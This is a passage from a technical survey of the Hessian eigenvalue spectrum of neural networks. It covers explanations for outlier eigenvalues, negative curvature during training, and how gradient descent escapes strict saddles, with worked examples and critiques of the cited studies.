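where m is a class average and d a deviation. With k classes, the first matrix has at most k non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights there are.

Suppose a network has 5,000 weights and ten equally common classes, and the class averages are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose also that the deviations have an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over all directions. The first matrix then has ten eigenvalues of 0.1. The second has 5,000 eigenvalues of 0.0002, because the same total is spread over 5,000 directions. The sum has ten outliers about 500 times as large as the bulk.

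Arjevani credits this approach to Fort and Ganguli (2019), who assumed that the deviations follow a random law, and to Papyan (2020), who estimated a finer decomposition directly from data. The approach explains why adding weights does not change the outliers, and it fits the split near the 8,192nd eigenvalue in language models. Meterez and colleagues found that the eigenvectors above the split lie mostly in the unembedding layer, the final layer, which scores each token. They connect this to *neural collapse*, the tendency late in training for all examples of a class to produce nearly the same activity in the last hidden layer.

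Another experiment supports this explanation. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) measured the Hessian spectrum of a trained language model with 1.5 billion weights on random data and on news text. The spectrum had a peak near zero and no outliers on random data, but it had outliers on news text, and more of them as the sample grew. A plausible reason for the increase is that a larger sample contains more distinct next tokens, which would mean more classes. But these runs used about 30 Lanczos steps, too few to test whether there are thousands of outliers.

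Classes can't explain the outliers in regression, which has no classes. Arjevani trained a network with two hidden layers and one output on normally distributed inputs, labelling each with the sum of its positive coordinates. The number of outliers grew in proportion to the input dimension d.

The simpler student network of the previous section shows where the large eigenvalues come from. About half of its d neurons are active on a typical input x, so changing the weights of every neuron by the same small vector v/√d, where v has length 1, changes the output by about (√d/2)(v·x). The average square of this change is d/4, and there are d perpendicular choices of v, which gives d eigenvalues near d/4. Enlarging every neuron in proportion adds roughly √(d/(2π)) to the output whatever the input, which gives one more eigenvalue, near d/(2π).

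The effects of all these changes add up across neurons, while changes that cancel between neurons account for the small eigenvalues. The derivative vectors can thus line up because of classes or because of a shared dependence on the inputs.

### Random matrices with spikes

The random-matrix models discussed earlier produced smooth spectra without outliers. Their successors add them by hand. A *spiked* random matrix is a random matrix plus a fixed one with only a few non-zero eigenvalues. Take a large random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill a semicircle of radius R, and add a fixed matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue θ. If θ is below R/2, the addition disappears into the semicircle. If θ is larger, one eigenvalue leaves the semicircle and sits at

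θ + R²/(4θ)

For R = 1, a spike of 0.4 produces no outlier, while a spike of 2 produces one at 2.125. The class decomposition is a model of this kind, with the class averages as spikes and the deviations as noise. Arjevani lists Liao and Mahoney (2021) and Granziol and others (2022) among the random-matrix accounts and accepts that they reproduce the broad shape of the spectrum.

Depth adds a second source of skew. The derivatives of a deep network contain products of weight matrices, and multiplying random matrices spreads out their singular values. For large square matrices with independent normal entries, scaled so that the squared singular values average 1, the largest squared singular value is 4 for one matrix, 6.75 for a product of two and about 9.5 for a product of three. As more matrices are multiplied, more of the other squared singular values are close to zero.

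Some work replaces the matrix model with a statistical law for the eigenvalues. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*, report that the spectra of well-trained networks follow power laws and explain this by maximum entropy. This method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those with certain fixed averages. Fixing the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, for example, gives a power law.

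The tail that Meterez and colleagues measured fits a generic explanation of this kind. Its exponent was about the same for every batch size, with and without Adam's rescaling, and its eigenvectors were spread over the layers roughly in proportion to layer size. However, many mechanisms produce power laws, so the exponent alone is weak evidence about the cause.

The main objection to explaining the skew with random-matrix theory is that the theory describes matrices whose size tends to infinity, but the skew already appears in the two-cluster network, which has only 18 weights. Its Hessian has many zero eigenvalues and isolated outliers.

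### Data against depth

Linear networks make it possible to separate the influence of the data from that of the architecture. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the eigenvalues of the Gauss–Newton term under squared loss. They assume inputs that vary equally in all directions, with variance c. They also assume *balanced* layers, which all have the same non-zero singular values σ₁, σ₂, … and line up with each other. Gradient flow preserves balance in a linear network that starts with it. For L layers, each pair of singular values gives the eigenvalue

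λᵢⱼ = c (σᵢ^(2(L−1)) + σᵢ^(2(L−2)) σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2(L−1)))

with one term for each layer.

Many of the zero eigenvalues follow from the formula regardless of the number of training examples. A linear network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights. The function it computes is a 784-by-10 matrix with 7,840 entries, so at most 7,840 independent weight changes can affect it to first order.

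Singh and colleagues put the limit lower, at 100 × 10 = 1,000 non-zero eigenvalues, but they leave out pairs in which one singular value is zero. For example, their limit for a network that computes b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂) is one non-zero eigenvalue, but with inputs of variance 1 it has two, b² and a₁² + a₂² + b². Under either limit, most of the eigenvalues of the 79,400-weight network are zero.

The data set the size of the largest eigenvalue. If the network fits its labels exactly, and each label is a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the sharpness is

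L · c^(1/L) · α^(1−1/L)

where α is the share of examples in the most common class. With two layers and c = 1, ten equal classes give a sharpness of 0.63, and a dataset with half its examples in one class gives 1.41. With four layers the two figures are 0.71 and 2.38.

Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time. Sharpness still rose with the largest class share when the layers started unbalanced or when they added tanh activations. The relation broke down with the original inputs, which vary much more in some directions than in others. This is a serious limitation because real inputs nearly always vary this way.

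In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) remove all imbalance from the data. Their inputs vary equally in all directions, and the target is a sum of r patterns of equal strength. At the end of training, the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian still fall into two groups, with the larger ones exactly L times the smaller ones.

The skew follows from the formula above. Every layer can change how the network maps one input direction to one output direction if the network already uses both directions, and the L contributions add up. If the network uses only one of them, only the first or last layer can make the change.

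Deng and colleagues confirmed this using four patterns and a network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, hidden layers of 20 units and three layers of weights. Of the 920 Hessian eigenvalues, 16 were about three times as large as another 72, and the rest were zero. The ratio still followed the number of layers in tanh networks with two to seven layers.

The title of Deng and colleagues' paper overstates this result. The number of large eigenvalues is r², where r is a property of the data. The ratio is also only 7 for seven layers, compared with 62,000 in *Hessian Surgery*. Deng and colleagues use "bulk" for the smaller group of non-zero eigenvalues, whereas the bulk in most measurements corresponds to their zero eigenvalues.

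The two papers describe the same formula in different ways. For ten equal classes, two layers and 784 inputs, it gives 100 eigenvalues of 0.63 and 7,740 of 0.32, a ratio of exactly 2 before rounding. When the patterns in the target have different strengths, their eigenvalues differ more in deeper networks. If one pattern is ten times as strong as another, the eigenvalues that each produces on its own differ by a factor of 10 with two layers, 22 with three and 63 with ten.

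### A broken symmetry

Arjevani's explanation starts from the repeated eigenvalues that symmetry produced in the previous section. A real network is not exactly symmetric, but it may be close to a symmetric reference network. In that case, each repeated eigenvalue of the reference becomes a cluster in the real network. Zero or small eigenvalues stay small, and a large repeated eigenvalue becomes a group of outliers.

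In the two-cluster problem, points come with equal probability from two normal distributions with identity covariance and centres (−1, −1) and (1, 1). Let s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂. The correct log-odds that a point belongs to the second cluster are 2s, and t carries no information about the cluster.

A network with two units in each of two hidden layers can compute this exactly. The first hidden layer computes max(0, s) and max(0, −s), at most one of which is non-zero for any point. Each unit of the second hidden layer copies one of them and subtracts a positive multiple of the other. The outputs are −s and s, so their difference z is 2s.

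When the predicted probabilities p are exactly right, the residual term averages to zero. The curvature of the loss along a small weight change is then the average of p(1 − p) times the square of the resulting change in the logit z.

First leave out all the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. This gives a network with 12 weights. When s is positive, only the first unit of each hidden layer is active, and a weight change alters z by

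A s + B t

Here A combines changes to five weights along the active path: two into the first hidden unit, one between the hidden layers and two out of the second hidden unit. B combines the changes to the two incoming weights differently. When s is negative, the other two units are active and have their own A and B.

Averaging gives eigenvalues of 0.208 for changes in A and 0.116 for changes in B. The two sides are mirror images and share no weights, so each of these eigenvalues occurs twice. The remaining eight eigenvalues are zero.

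Biases in the hidden layers add a constant to the change in z on each side. The two sides are still separate mirror images, so all the non-zero eigenvalues still come in pairs. The two output biases are different, because they act on both sides at once. They break the symmetry:

| Network | Weights | Zero eigenvalues | Non-zero eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biases | 12 | 8 | 0.208 (twice), 0.116 (twice) |
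| Biases in the hidden layers | 16 | 10 | 0.391 (twice), 0.116 (twice), 0.048 (twice) |
| Biases everywhere | 18 | 12 | 0.499, 0.391, 0.116 (twice), 0.056, 0.048 |

The last row describes the smallest network of Sagun, Bottou and LeCun. The largest pair of eigenvalues has split into two outliers, matching the two isolated eigenvalues they found. Moving along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.499 raises the odds of one class on every input, as an output bias does. Moving along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.391 makes the network more or less confident about both classes. An output bias cannot produce that change, so this eigenvalue is unchanged.

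Arjevani derives the pattern of pairs and zeros from symmetry, and uses Cauchy's interlacing theorem to limit how far the pairs can split. Adding a positive semidefinite rank-one matrix to a symmetric matrix can raise each eigenvalue no further than the next one above it, so when two eigenvalues are equal, one of them does not change.

The Hessian has this symmetry, but the weights generally do not. The second hidden layer can subtract any two positive multiples, and if they differ, no relabelling of the units leaves the weights unchanged. The Hessian still has its pairs, because those two weights only push an inactive unit further below zero. The symmetry argument in the previous section does not cover this case because it relied on the weights being symmetric.

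With more clusters, the reference is a dataset whose k centres are perpendicular to each other, so relabelling the clusters changes nothing. If the real centres are placed randomly, Arjevani uses the nearest perpendicular arrangement. At the reference, the Hessian has a large eigenvalue repeated k − 1 times, which splits into k − 1 outliers when the centres move back to their real positions. In the family of minima that Arjevani studies, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay away from zero as k grows. With 15 clusters, 15 inputs and hidden layers of 30 units, that is 29 out of 1,800 eigenvalues. The nine outliers in *Hessian Surgery* would match the count of k − 1 if they correspond to the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

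The account also covers regression. A network with d = 10 inputs and two hidden layers of width 10 has 231 weights. At the global minima that Arjevani analyses, symmetry leaves its Hessian with 120 zero eigenvalues and at most ten distinct non-zero ones, if one measures the length of a weight change in a way that respects the symmetry. With ordinary length, the repeated eigenvalues spread into clusters, because eigenvalues depend on how one measures distance between weight settings.

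Arjevani observed this spreading in the last layers of a network trained on MNIST, where the ten digits become approximately interchangeable. The Hessian also has a near-zero bulk at random starting weights, by a similar argument. The Hessian averaged over random starting weights has an eigenvalue that occurs at least (h − 1)² times, where h is the width of the hidden layers, and the magnitude of this eigenvalue shrinks at least as fast as 1/h.

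Of the five explanations, the symmetry explanation covers the most cases: tiny networks, unlimited data, regression, and points where the residual term matters. Its weakness is that it needs a nearby symmetric reference. Arjevani's detailed analysis concerns networks with two hidden layers on artificial data, and most of the applications to deeper networks are sketches. Ordinary text is probably far from symmetric, since common words are thousands of times as frequent as rare ones. The tail that Meterez and colleagues measured is smooth, with no obvious clusters, so either the symmetry is so badly broken that the clusters have merged, or the tail has another cause.

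### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts are compatible. The class decomposition is a spiked random matrix whose spikes have a known origin. When the classes are interchangeable, it also gives the same number of outliers as the symmetric reference, to within one. A shortage of examples and redundant weights both create zero eigenvalues, and whichever limits the rank more determines how many there are. Depth amplifies any inequality already in the data.

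Random-matrix and symmetry explanations disagree about what organises the spectrum once the class structure is accounted for. Gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues could help decide between them, because the eigenvalues of a generic random matrix repel each other, while symmetry makes eigenvalues coincide exactly. One could train small networks on a series of datasets that approach perfect symmetry, for example by moving the centres of the data clusters step by step towards perpendicular positions. If Arjevani is right, the gaps within each cluster of eigenvalues should shrink to zero as the data approach symmetry. If the Hessian instead behaves like a spiked random matrix, noise would keep the bulk eigenvalues apart.

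This test needs the complete spectrum. In exact arithmetic, Lanczos iteration started from one vector finds a repeated eigenvalue only once, and spurious copies from rounding errors would look like repeats.

For language models, a better test would use artificial text in which every token is equally common and plays the same role, so that the data have a symmetric reference by construction. If the spectrum split into clusters, the smooth tail on ordinary text could be the remains of a badly broken symmetry. If the same power law appeared, uneven word frequencies could not be its cause, and the generic explanations would become more plausible.

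## Negative eigenvalues in trained networks

Explanations of the skewed spectrum mostly concern its large positive eigenvalues and the mass near zero. Sagun and colleagues found that some eigenvalues in their small networks stayed negative even after long training. So when a network's loss has stopped falling, moving its weights in some direction might still lower it.

The negative eigenvalues start out large and shrink during training. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* reports that they dominate the spectrum of image classifiers at random starting weights, and that the large ones disappear after about 400 training steps. Some negative eigenvalues remained at the end of training, orders of magnitude smaller than the positive ones. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes the same decline in networks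 that learn to satisfy a differential equation. Their most negative eigenvalue had a magnitude between 10 and 100 at the start and decayed to about zero.

### Why they shrink as the loss falls

Negative eigenvalues can come only from the residual term of the Hessian, in which the errors multiply the second derivatives of the network's output. This puts a limit on their size. Let c be the largest curvature, upward or downward, that the output has along any direction on any example. Under squared loss, the residual term's curvature along any direction is at least −c times the average absolute error. The Gauss–Newton term can only raise this, and the average absolute error is at most √(2L), so

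−λ_min ≤ c √(2L)

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue and L the loss. The two-weight network reaches this limit. Its output ab has c = 1, and at (1.05, 1.05) the loss is 0.00525, so √(2L) is 0.1025, exactly the size of the negative eigenvalue there.

Cross-entropy gives a tighter limit. If the network assigns probability p to the correct class, the absolute errors across all classes add up to 2(1 − p), which is at most −2 ln p, twice the loss on that example. So −λ_min is at most 2cL, where c now covers every output. When the loss falls to a hundredth of its value, so does this limit, while the limit for squared loss falls only to a tenth. Both limits hold at any setting of the weights, critical or not, but they are weaker if c grows during training.

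Deng and colleagues prove the decline for deep linear networks. Under their assumptions, the gap between the loss and its minimum bounds the size of the residual term, which decays exponentially during training.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training*, study very wide nonlinear networks and scale the output so that the network's first derivatives hardly change during training. As the hidden layers widen, the sum of the squares of the residual term's eigenvalues stays finite, but the sums of their third and higher powers go to zero. The term must therefore have very many eigenvalues, all very small. For example, 10,000 eigenvalues of size 0.01 have squares that add up to 1 and fourth powers that add up to 0.0001.

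Jacot and colleagues also prove that the two parts of the Hessian act on perpendicular sets of directions in this limit. The Gauss–Newton term therefore does not cancel the residual term's negative eigenvalues, which remain in the full Hessian. The sum of the squares of these eigenvalues is quadratic in the errors, so it goes to zero as the network fits its data. The predictions matched averages over 250 networks with two hidden layers of 5,000 units, trained on 256 small digit images.

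The wide limit understates negative curvature in ordinary networks, whose first derivatives change during training. Jacot and colleagues find that under a different output scaling, which allows this change, the residual term at the start of training is larger relative to the Gauss–Newton term by a factor of the square root of the width. Under this scaling, their result for the higher powers should fail too. The larger residual term is consistent with the large negative eigenvalues that other researchers measured at random starting weights.

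Because text does not determine its next token, even a perfect language model makes large errors on individual examples, and its loss never approaches zero. The residual term can still vanish on average if the model's probabilities are exactly right, since the errors then cancel across the possible next tokens. If the probabilities are imperfect, some of the residual term remains at the end of training, and negative eigenvalues may remain too.

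### Slightly above a valley floor

The limits above say how large a negative eigenvalue can be, but not why a nearly trained network should have one. Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trace it to the shape of the valley in which training ends. Suppose that the minima form a flat valley floor. Let z be the position along the floor and x the displacement up the wall, and let the steepness of the wall vary along the valley:

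L = ½ λ(z) x²

The loss L = ½λ(z)x² is zero everywhere on the valley floor, where x = 0, so the curvature along z is also zero there. Above the floor, the curvature along z is ½λ″(z)x², or Lλ″/λ, which is negative where the steepness λ has a peak because λ″ is negative. If λ = 1/(1 + z²), the curvature along z at z = 0 is −2L. A network at z = 0 and x = 0.1 therefore has a loss of 0.005 and an eigenvalue of −0.01. Moving in either direction along z lowers its loss because the walls become less steep, but the floor is no lower anywhere.

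The noise from training on random batches keeps a network's loss above its minimum. Wei and Schwab predict that the average negative curvature is then proportional to the training loss. To test this, they trained a network with one hidden layer and 6,220 weights on 500 MNIST digits. They used label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, so that the loss had a minimum at finite weights.

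Wei and Schwab trained a network by gradient descent for 10,000 passes, which brought it to a minimum, and then continued training with batches of 5 to 250 examples and step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The loss hovered around a different value for each combination. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly linear in the training loss, with a slope of about −40 and an intercept of −0.00001. The negative eigenvalues therefore add up to about −0.04 at a loss of 0.001, and the fitted line gives a sum of almost zero at zero loss.

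With smoothed labels, the errors near a minimum shrink only as the square root of the excess loss, so the residual term could have produced a square-root curve instead of a straight line. It does so in the two-weight network, because the valley floor bends. Wei and Schwab found a straight line, so in their network the bending either contributed little or largely cancelled out over the 500 examples. However, all the runs started from one minimum, so the experiment covers only one neighbourhood of one small network.

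### How far the downward curve extends

An eigenvalue describes the loss only near the current weights. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, measured how far from those weights the description holds. They trained a convolutional ReLU network with about 3.3 million weights on MNIST, then moved the weights along one eigenvector at a time and compared the true loss with its quadratic approximation. Each move was a step size α times the gradient's component along that eigenvector.

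Along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the approximation remained acceptable even at α = 1. Along the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, it was reasonable for small steps but became inaccurate once α exceeded about 0.05. Alain and colleagues show the curves for training step 50 and report the same behaviour throughout the run. The optimiser's steps were much smaller than 0.1, where the approximation was still good.

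The approximation has to fail sooner or later, because a quadratic that curves downward falls without limit and the true loss cannot go below zero. In the two-weight network at (1.05, 1.05), the eigenvector for −0.1025 increases one weight and decreases the other. After moving a distance s along it, the loss is

½ (0.1025 − s²/2)²

The curvature along this line is −0.1025 + 1.5s², which turns positive at s = 0.26. The quadratic approximation reaches zero loss at s = 0.32 and keeps falling, while the true loss reaches zero at s = 0.45 and then rises. Moving in the direction of the negative eigenvalue therefore does lower the loss, but descending along the gradient reaches the same valley floor after a distance of 0.07, less than a sixth as far.

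Negative curvature was also short-lived during training. Alain and colleagues took the most negative eigenvector at step 2,500 and measured the curvature in that fixed direction over 10,000 steps. It was negative at step 2,500 but positive at many other steps. The curvature along the top eigenvectors from steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 followed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so those directions were stable.

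They then searched along each eigenvector for the step that lowered the loss most. For positive eigenvalues the best step size was about 1/λ, as it would be for an exact quadratic. For negative eigenvalues it had no visible relation to λ, and so did not follow the 1/|λ| rule that Dauphin and colleagues had recommended for escaping saddles.

A typical direction of negative curvature allowed a larger reduction in the loss than a typical direction of positive curvature. The positive directions allowed a larger total reduction because there were far more of them. As training went on, the possible reductions along positive directions shrank, while those along negative directions stayed about the same. Alain and colleagues conclude that existing optimisers make poor use of negative curvature.

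Their totals are less reliable than the comparison between single directions. They searched along each direction separately, so the totals can count the same reduction twice. In the two-weight network at (1.05, 1.05), moving along either the gradient or the negative eigenvector can lower the loss by 0.005, but the loss can fall by only 0.005 altogether. The calculation also left out all the eigenvalues of small magnitude, more than 99.99% of the spectrum. It used a fixed subset of the training images, so some of the negative directions may lower the loss only on that subset. Because the network used ReLUs, part of the gap between the eigenvalues and the measured curvature could come from kinks that automatic differentiation ignores.

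Later work supports the view that negative curvature is useful to an optimiser. The usual remedy for Newton's method at saddles is to alter the Hessian until every eigenvalue is positive, which discards information about negative curvature. In *Don't Be So Positive*, Shea and Schmidt (2024) keep the Hessian as it is and allow negative step sizes, so the method steps backwards when the computed direction leads uphill. In their experiments, this often worked better than altering the Hessian.

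In *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to remove negative eigenvalues by penalising an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. The bound equals the mean of the eigenvalues plus √(D − 1) times their standard deviation, where D is the number of weights. Reducing the spread lowers the largest eigenvalue and raises the smallest. The formula covers only networks with one hidden layer and cross-entropy loss on two classes.

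### The edge of convexity

Evidence from small networks on digit images may not carry over to modern models. Cai and colleagues measured the smallest and largest eigenvalues during training of language models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights. They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, most of them on web text. They used the stochastic power iteration described earlier to avoid the downward bias of single-batch estimates.

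They call the relative size of the negative curvature the *saddleness*:

ν = max(0, −λ_min) / λ_max

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. A saddleness of 0.1 means that the steepest downward curvature is a tenth of the steepest upward curvature. Training is at the *edge of convexity* when λ_min is negative but the saddleness is small. In their experiments, "small" means at most 0.1. After the warm-up, the opening phase in which the step size rises, most checkpoints met this criterion.

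The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Cai and colleagues therefore use the eigenvalues of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling, plus the shrinkage rate, usually 0.1. Rescaling the weights changes the sizes of the eigenvalues but not the number of negative ones, and adding a positive constant can only raise them. A negative eigenvalue in this matrix therefore implies one in the ordinary Hessian, although the ratio between the smallest and largest may differ. The same pattern appeared in the ordinary Hessian of two image classifiers they trained with stochastic gradient descent.

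Even slight negative curvature ruins a quadratic model of the loss built at a checkpoint, because the growth factor along a negative eigenvector, 1 + η|λ|, exceeds 1 at every positive step size η. Suppose that the saddleness is 0.1, and consider plain gradient descent at the largest step size that the positive eigenvalues allow, 2/λ_max:

| Step size | Growth per step | After 25 steps | After 250 steps |
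|---|---|---|---|
| 2/λ_max | 1.2 | 95 times | 6 × 10¹⁹ times |
| 1/λ_max | 1.1 | 11 times | 2 × 10¹⁰ times |
| 0.2/λ_max | 1.02 | 1.6 times | 141 times |

A smaller step size delays the divergence without preventing it. As the displacement grows, the quadratic loss falls towards minus infinity.

Cai and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding a penalty that raised every eigenvalue equally. At one checkpoint of the 43-million-weight model, they simulated training on the quadratic at a range of step sizes. Without the penalty, they found no sharp boundary between stable and unstable step sizes. A sharp boundary appeared with a penalty of about 408, enough to cancel the estimated negative eigenvalue, and also with a penalty of 600. The remaining instability came from large positive eigenvalues, which set a definite limit on the step size.

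Real training stays stable because the Hessian changes as the weights move. Measurements by Alain and colleagues suggest that each step is small enough for the quadratic approximation to be accurate, but that the curvature in a given direction soon turns positive, so growth in that direction does not compound over hundreds of steps. Cai and colleagues did not track individual directions of negative curvature, and they leave a full theory of this stability to future work.

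Their method estimates the Hessian's smallest eigenvalue by adding a trial constant to every eigenvalue and testing whether repeated multiplication by the shifted matrix makes a vector blow up. It uses bisection to find the smallest constant that prevents this, then reports minus the upper end of the final interval. Because that upper end is always positive, the method reports a negative eigenvalue even where none exists. A tiny negative estimate is therefore not evidence of negative curvature. Estimates in the hundreds are stronger evidence, because their magnitude is probably much larger than the width of the final interval.

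At the three smallest peak step sizes, 26 or 27 of the 30 checkpoints met the criterion for each of the three larger models. Since the estimate is always negative, the others must have failed because they had too much negative curvature, with saddleness above 0.1. Exceptions became more common at larger step sizes. For the 104-million-weight model, 18 of 30 checkpoints met the criterion at the next three peak step sizes. Saddleness of at most 0.1 is therefore typical of well-chosen step sizes but not of training in general.

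Negative curvature also weakened when the step size decayed. In the runs of the 43-million-weight model that varied the decay, once the step size was below half its peak, the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue fell from about 850 to between 56 and 540, and the saddleness fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less. This roughly fits Wei and Schwab's valley picture, since smaller steps let the network settle closer to the floor. However, Adam's rescaling also changes during the decay, so these runs don't isolate the effect of step size.

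### A plateau with a way down

Some negative eigenvalues do correspond to directions that lead to a large reduction in the loss. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) introduces a task that makes training pause. A small transformer reads a six-character string and a two-character selector and must produce a four-character answer. Each string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which one is right.

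The network, with about 600,000 weights, first learned which K answers belong to each string and ignored the selector. Guessing evenly among those K answers gives a loss of ln K, about 3.0 for K = 20. The loss stayed there for thousands of steps and then fell to nearly zero as the network began to use the selector.

Sahasrabudhe estimated the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues during training. On the plateau with K = 20, the largest was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. As the loss fell, the largest jumped to between 30 and 80. After convergence, the smallest was about +0.0001.

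A negative eigenvalue can be tiny even when the loss is high, as it is on the plateau. In the Hessian's residual term, the large errors there multiply the output's second derivatives, but the resulting downward curvature is still hundreds of times smaller than the largest upward curvature. Sahasrabudhe attributes the small gradient on the plateau to K competing pulls that cancel within each group of answers. Similar cancellation could keep the residual term small, though Sahasrabudhe did not test this.

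The reported figures for the negative eigenvalue are not entirely consistent. A largest eigenvalue of 2.8 and a smallest of −0.005 differ in magnitude by a factor of about 560, but the average ratio over the plateau checkpoints for K = 20 was 12,100. If the largest eigenvalue was still 2.8, that ratio gives a smallest eigenvalue of only about −0.0002. The value −0.005 is therefore, at best, representative of the more strongly curved checkpoints.

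The positive estimate after convergence is also less conclusive than the negative one before it. Sahasrabudhe used 50 rounds of power iteration on batches of 512 examples, which can never give an estimate below the batch's true smallest eigenvalue. A negative estimate therefore proves that a downward direction exists for those examples. An estimate of +0.0001 does not rule out a slightly negative eigenvalue, so the claim that the network had reached a local minimum is unproven. The sign did stay the same when Sahasrabudhe varied the batch size from 256 to 2,048 examples and the number of rounds from 25 to 200.

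### Saddle or passing feature

Negative eigenvalues in a trained network may mean that it is near a saddle, and that an optimiser better at following the negative directions could still lower the loss. Or the negative curvature may be local to the current weights and disappear once they move a short way. Negative eigenvalues alone do not show which is true, because the gradient is rarely zero where researchers measure them. The answer depends on whether the negative directions lead to a lower loss than the network would reach by continuing down the slopes it is already on.

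In the two-weight network at (1.05, 1.05), directions of negative curvature lead to the same valley floor as the gradient. At the origin, the gradient is zero and only the negative eigenvector leads down. Sahasrabudhe's plateau resembles the origin. The loss remained at ln K until the network learned to use the selector, then fell as far as it could. No one has shown that the network left along the measured eigenvector, but the loss could still fall substantially from a region where the curvature was barely negative.

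For networks that fit their training data, the evidence favours the local reading. Wei and Schwab's line passes almost exactly through zero, so the negative eigenvalues in their experiment disappear as the loss approaches zero. Alain and colleagues found that the approximation failed after a short step and that the negative directions did not last. They also found that these directions offered as much loss reduction late in training as early on, which is evidence against the local reading, but their searches may have included reductions that ordinary descent would have achieved anyway.

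It is harder to tell which reading applies to language models because their loss does not go to zero. The decline in negative curvature as the step size decays fits the local reading. So does the success of Meterez and colleagues' quadratic model late in training. That model is built from the Gauss–Newton term and has no negative curvature, so it should have failed if negative directions were the main route to lower loss at that stage. Early in training, the same model soon lost accuracy, so negative curvature may matter more then.

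A direct test would be to continue training a language model from a checkpoint with a much larger batch and a much smaller step size, so that noise no longer keeps the weights above the valley floor. If the smallest eigenvalue went to zero as the loss levelled off, the negative curvature at the checkpoint would have been caused by the noise. If the eigenvalue instead settled at a clearly negative value, the network would be near a saddle, and a search along the corresponding eigenvector would show how much further the loss could fall.

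## How gradient descent leaves a strict saddle

The gradient is zero at a strict saddle and small near it, so gradient descent moves away slowly at first. The escape time follows from the update rule near a critical point.

### The escape time

Suppose the weights are a small distance ε from a saddle, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −μ. Each step multiplies that distance by 1 + ημ, so the distance reaches 1 after

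t = ln(1/ε) / ln(1 + ημ) ≈ ln(1/ε) / (ημ)

steps. The choice of 1 as the finish is arbitrary, and stopping at ½ would save only about ln 2/(ημ) steps.

In the two-weight network, the saddle at the origin has μ = 1. With a step size of 0.1 and a starting point on the line a = b, 0.001 from the saddle, the formula gives about 72 steps. Gradient descent on the true loss takes 76, because the downward curvature weakens on the way to the valley. The loss falls by less than 1% over the first 48 steps, so a plot of it shows a plateau and then a sudden drop, although the displacement grows by about 10% per step from the beginning.

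| Most negative eigenvalue | Steps from ε = 0.001 | Steps from ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 72 | 145 |
| −0.1 | 694 | 1,388 |
| −0.005 | about 13,800 | about 27,600 |

Gradient descent takes 72 steps to escape a saddle with one negative eigenvalue, −1, when the weights start displaced by 0.001 along its eigenvector. Starting a thousand times closer to the saddle only doubles the time, while an eigenvalue 200 times smaller in magnitude makes the escape about 190 times longer. The number of negative eigenvalues matters much less than their magnitude. If the weights are displaced by ε along each of k equally steep eigenvectors, their total displacement is √k ε, so doubling k saves fewer than four of the 72 steps. Even with 10,000 eigenvalues of −0.005 and a displacement of 0.001 along each eigenvector, the escape takes about 4,600 steps.

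A larger step size cannot fully make up for a small μ, because the largest positive eigenvalue limits the step size. The extreme eigenvalues of Sahasrabudhe's plateau are about 2.8 and −0.005. With these eigenvalues and a step size of 1/2.8, plain gradient descent would need about 3,900 steps to leave a saddle, starting from ε = 0.001.

The same logarithm appears in nonlinear networks. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies gradient flow on squared loss with smooth activations such as tanh. If two layers of weights start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the escape time is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ, where Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target and averaging. In the two-weight network Γ is 1, which is also the size of the negative eigenvalue at the origin. With three or more small layers,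 the saddle can lack a negative eigenvalue, and escape then takes much longer than logarithmic time.

### Why almost every start misses the saddle

The escape time is infinite when ε = 0, that is, when the weights have no displacement at all along the negative eigenvectors. Lee and colleagues prove that a random start almost never leads into a saddle this way. They assume that

- the loss has continuous second derivatives, and no Hessian eigenvalue anywhere exceeds some constant K in size
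- the step size is constant and smaller than 1/K
- the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a normal distribution

The probability of converging to any given strict saddle is then zero.

Near the origin of the two-weight network, the starting points that lead to the saddle form the line a = −b, which has zero area. For a general loss, Lee and colleagues use the *stable manifold theorem* from dynamical systems. By this theorem, every point close to the saddle from which gradient descent stays nearby lies on a smooth surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of negative eigenvalues.

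A run that starts far away and converges to the saddle must eventually land on this surface. The proof therefore traces the surface backwards through every earlier step, which the limit on the step size makes possible. Two different points cannot move to the same place in one step, because their gradients would have to differ by 1/η times the distance between them, and they can differ by at most K times that distance, which is less. The update thus has a smooth inverse, which maps sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. The union of countably many such sets also has zero volume.

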